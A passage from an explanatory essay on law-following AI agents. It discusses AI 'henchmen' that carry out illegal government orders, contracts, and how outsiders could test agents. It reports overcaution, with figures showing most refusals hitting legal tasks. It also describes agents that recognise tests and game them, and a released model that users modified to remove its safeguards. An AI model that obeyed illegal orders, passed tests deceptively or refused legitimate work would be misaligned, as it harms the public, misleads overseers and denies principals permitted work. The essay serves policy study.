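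This matters most in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state from liability. Suppose a senior official would gain 6 from an illegal search and faces no penalty for ordering it. A human subordinate who feared prison as much as losing 20 would refuse, because the threat would provide deterrence of 9, but a henchman would carry out the search. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

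Nobody has tested whether AI agents working for a government would obey illegal orders. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, GPT-4 obeyed dishonest instructions much more often than people did, but the stakes were small and the model is now old. Some human officials also obey illegal orders, but replacing officials with AI agents that always obey would remove the ones who refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen, because a principal who wants to break the law would prefer one. They propose penalising people for developing or using henchmen in many settings. For high-stakes work, especially in government, they propose requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone can deploy it.

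### What obedience to the law would not cover

A supplier needs an agent to keep its contracts as well as refuse to commit crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and fraud, but breaking a contract is usually neither a crime nor a tort. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. An agent that read the law this way might break the contract and leave its principal to pay the damages.

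The law of fraud would help the supplier a little. In common-law countries, making a promise that you do not intend to keep can be fraud. A law-following agent would therefore have to refuse to sign a contract if it could foresee breaking it. The supplier would avoid a loss, but the principal would still lose a deal worth 10. To win that deal, the principal would need an agent built to keep its contracts.

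Building an agent to obey the law, like writing a penalty into its objective, spares the principal the harm of wrongful sanctions and leaves outsiders no punishment to threaten the agent with. But some outsiders can change the law. If a host government could turn its demands into law, it could control a foreign trade negotiator built to obey all local laws as easily as it could control an ambassador without immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws agents should follow and how strictly.

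Law-following agents could also be too cautious. Suppose two of every 100 tasks are illegal, and an agent refuses 90 per cent of illegal tasks and 5 per cent of legal ones. It would refuse about 6.7 of every 100 tasks, and nearly three-quarters of those would be legal. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents take some legal risks, which would reduce refusals of legal tasks but allow more illegal acts.

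Even perfect obedience to the law might not protect outsiders, because legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), some acts that are harmless when a person does them could be harmful when AI systems do them much faster or on a much larger scale. Large numbers of AI agents might, for instance, learn to get around rules against market manipulation. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. Research on these questions is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) did not try to state a consensus.

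### How outsiders could check

If outsiders rely on an AI agent's training, rather than on what someone would lose if the agent misbehaves, they have to predict how it will behave. The obvious way is to test it.

The number of tests needed depends on how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose a supplier will deal with an agent only if it keeps at least 60 per cent of its promises. An agent that kept exactly 60 per cent would pass six tests in a row less than 5 per cent of the time, so six successes would be fairly good evidence that an agent meets the supplier's standard. A legislature that wanted similar confidence that a government agent obeyed fewer than one illegal order in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

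These calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that the proposal depends on lasting, verifiable compliance and might reward agents that only appear to obey. An agent that could recognise tests might pass all 30,000 and still break the law later. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, likewise warns that agents could game tests of whether they feel bound by the law. He does not think sanctions would solve the problem either, because highly capable agents could find loopholes.

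The principal may also change the agent after the tests. Arbel and colleagues point to a model released by OpenAI, which users modified to remove most of the safeguards. Xu describes special hardware that can prove which code is running without revealing secret information. A supplier could use this to check that she is dealing with the program that passed the tests. She would need to check again when the promise was due, or arrange for only that program to control the payment.

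Such checks are harder when the principal is a government, because the officials who might want a henchman may also control the tests. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that society should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. The testers would therefore need to be independent of the officials in charge and to include illegal orders that appeared to come from those officials. They would also need to keep testing after deployment, since the officials might be able to retrain or replace the agents.
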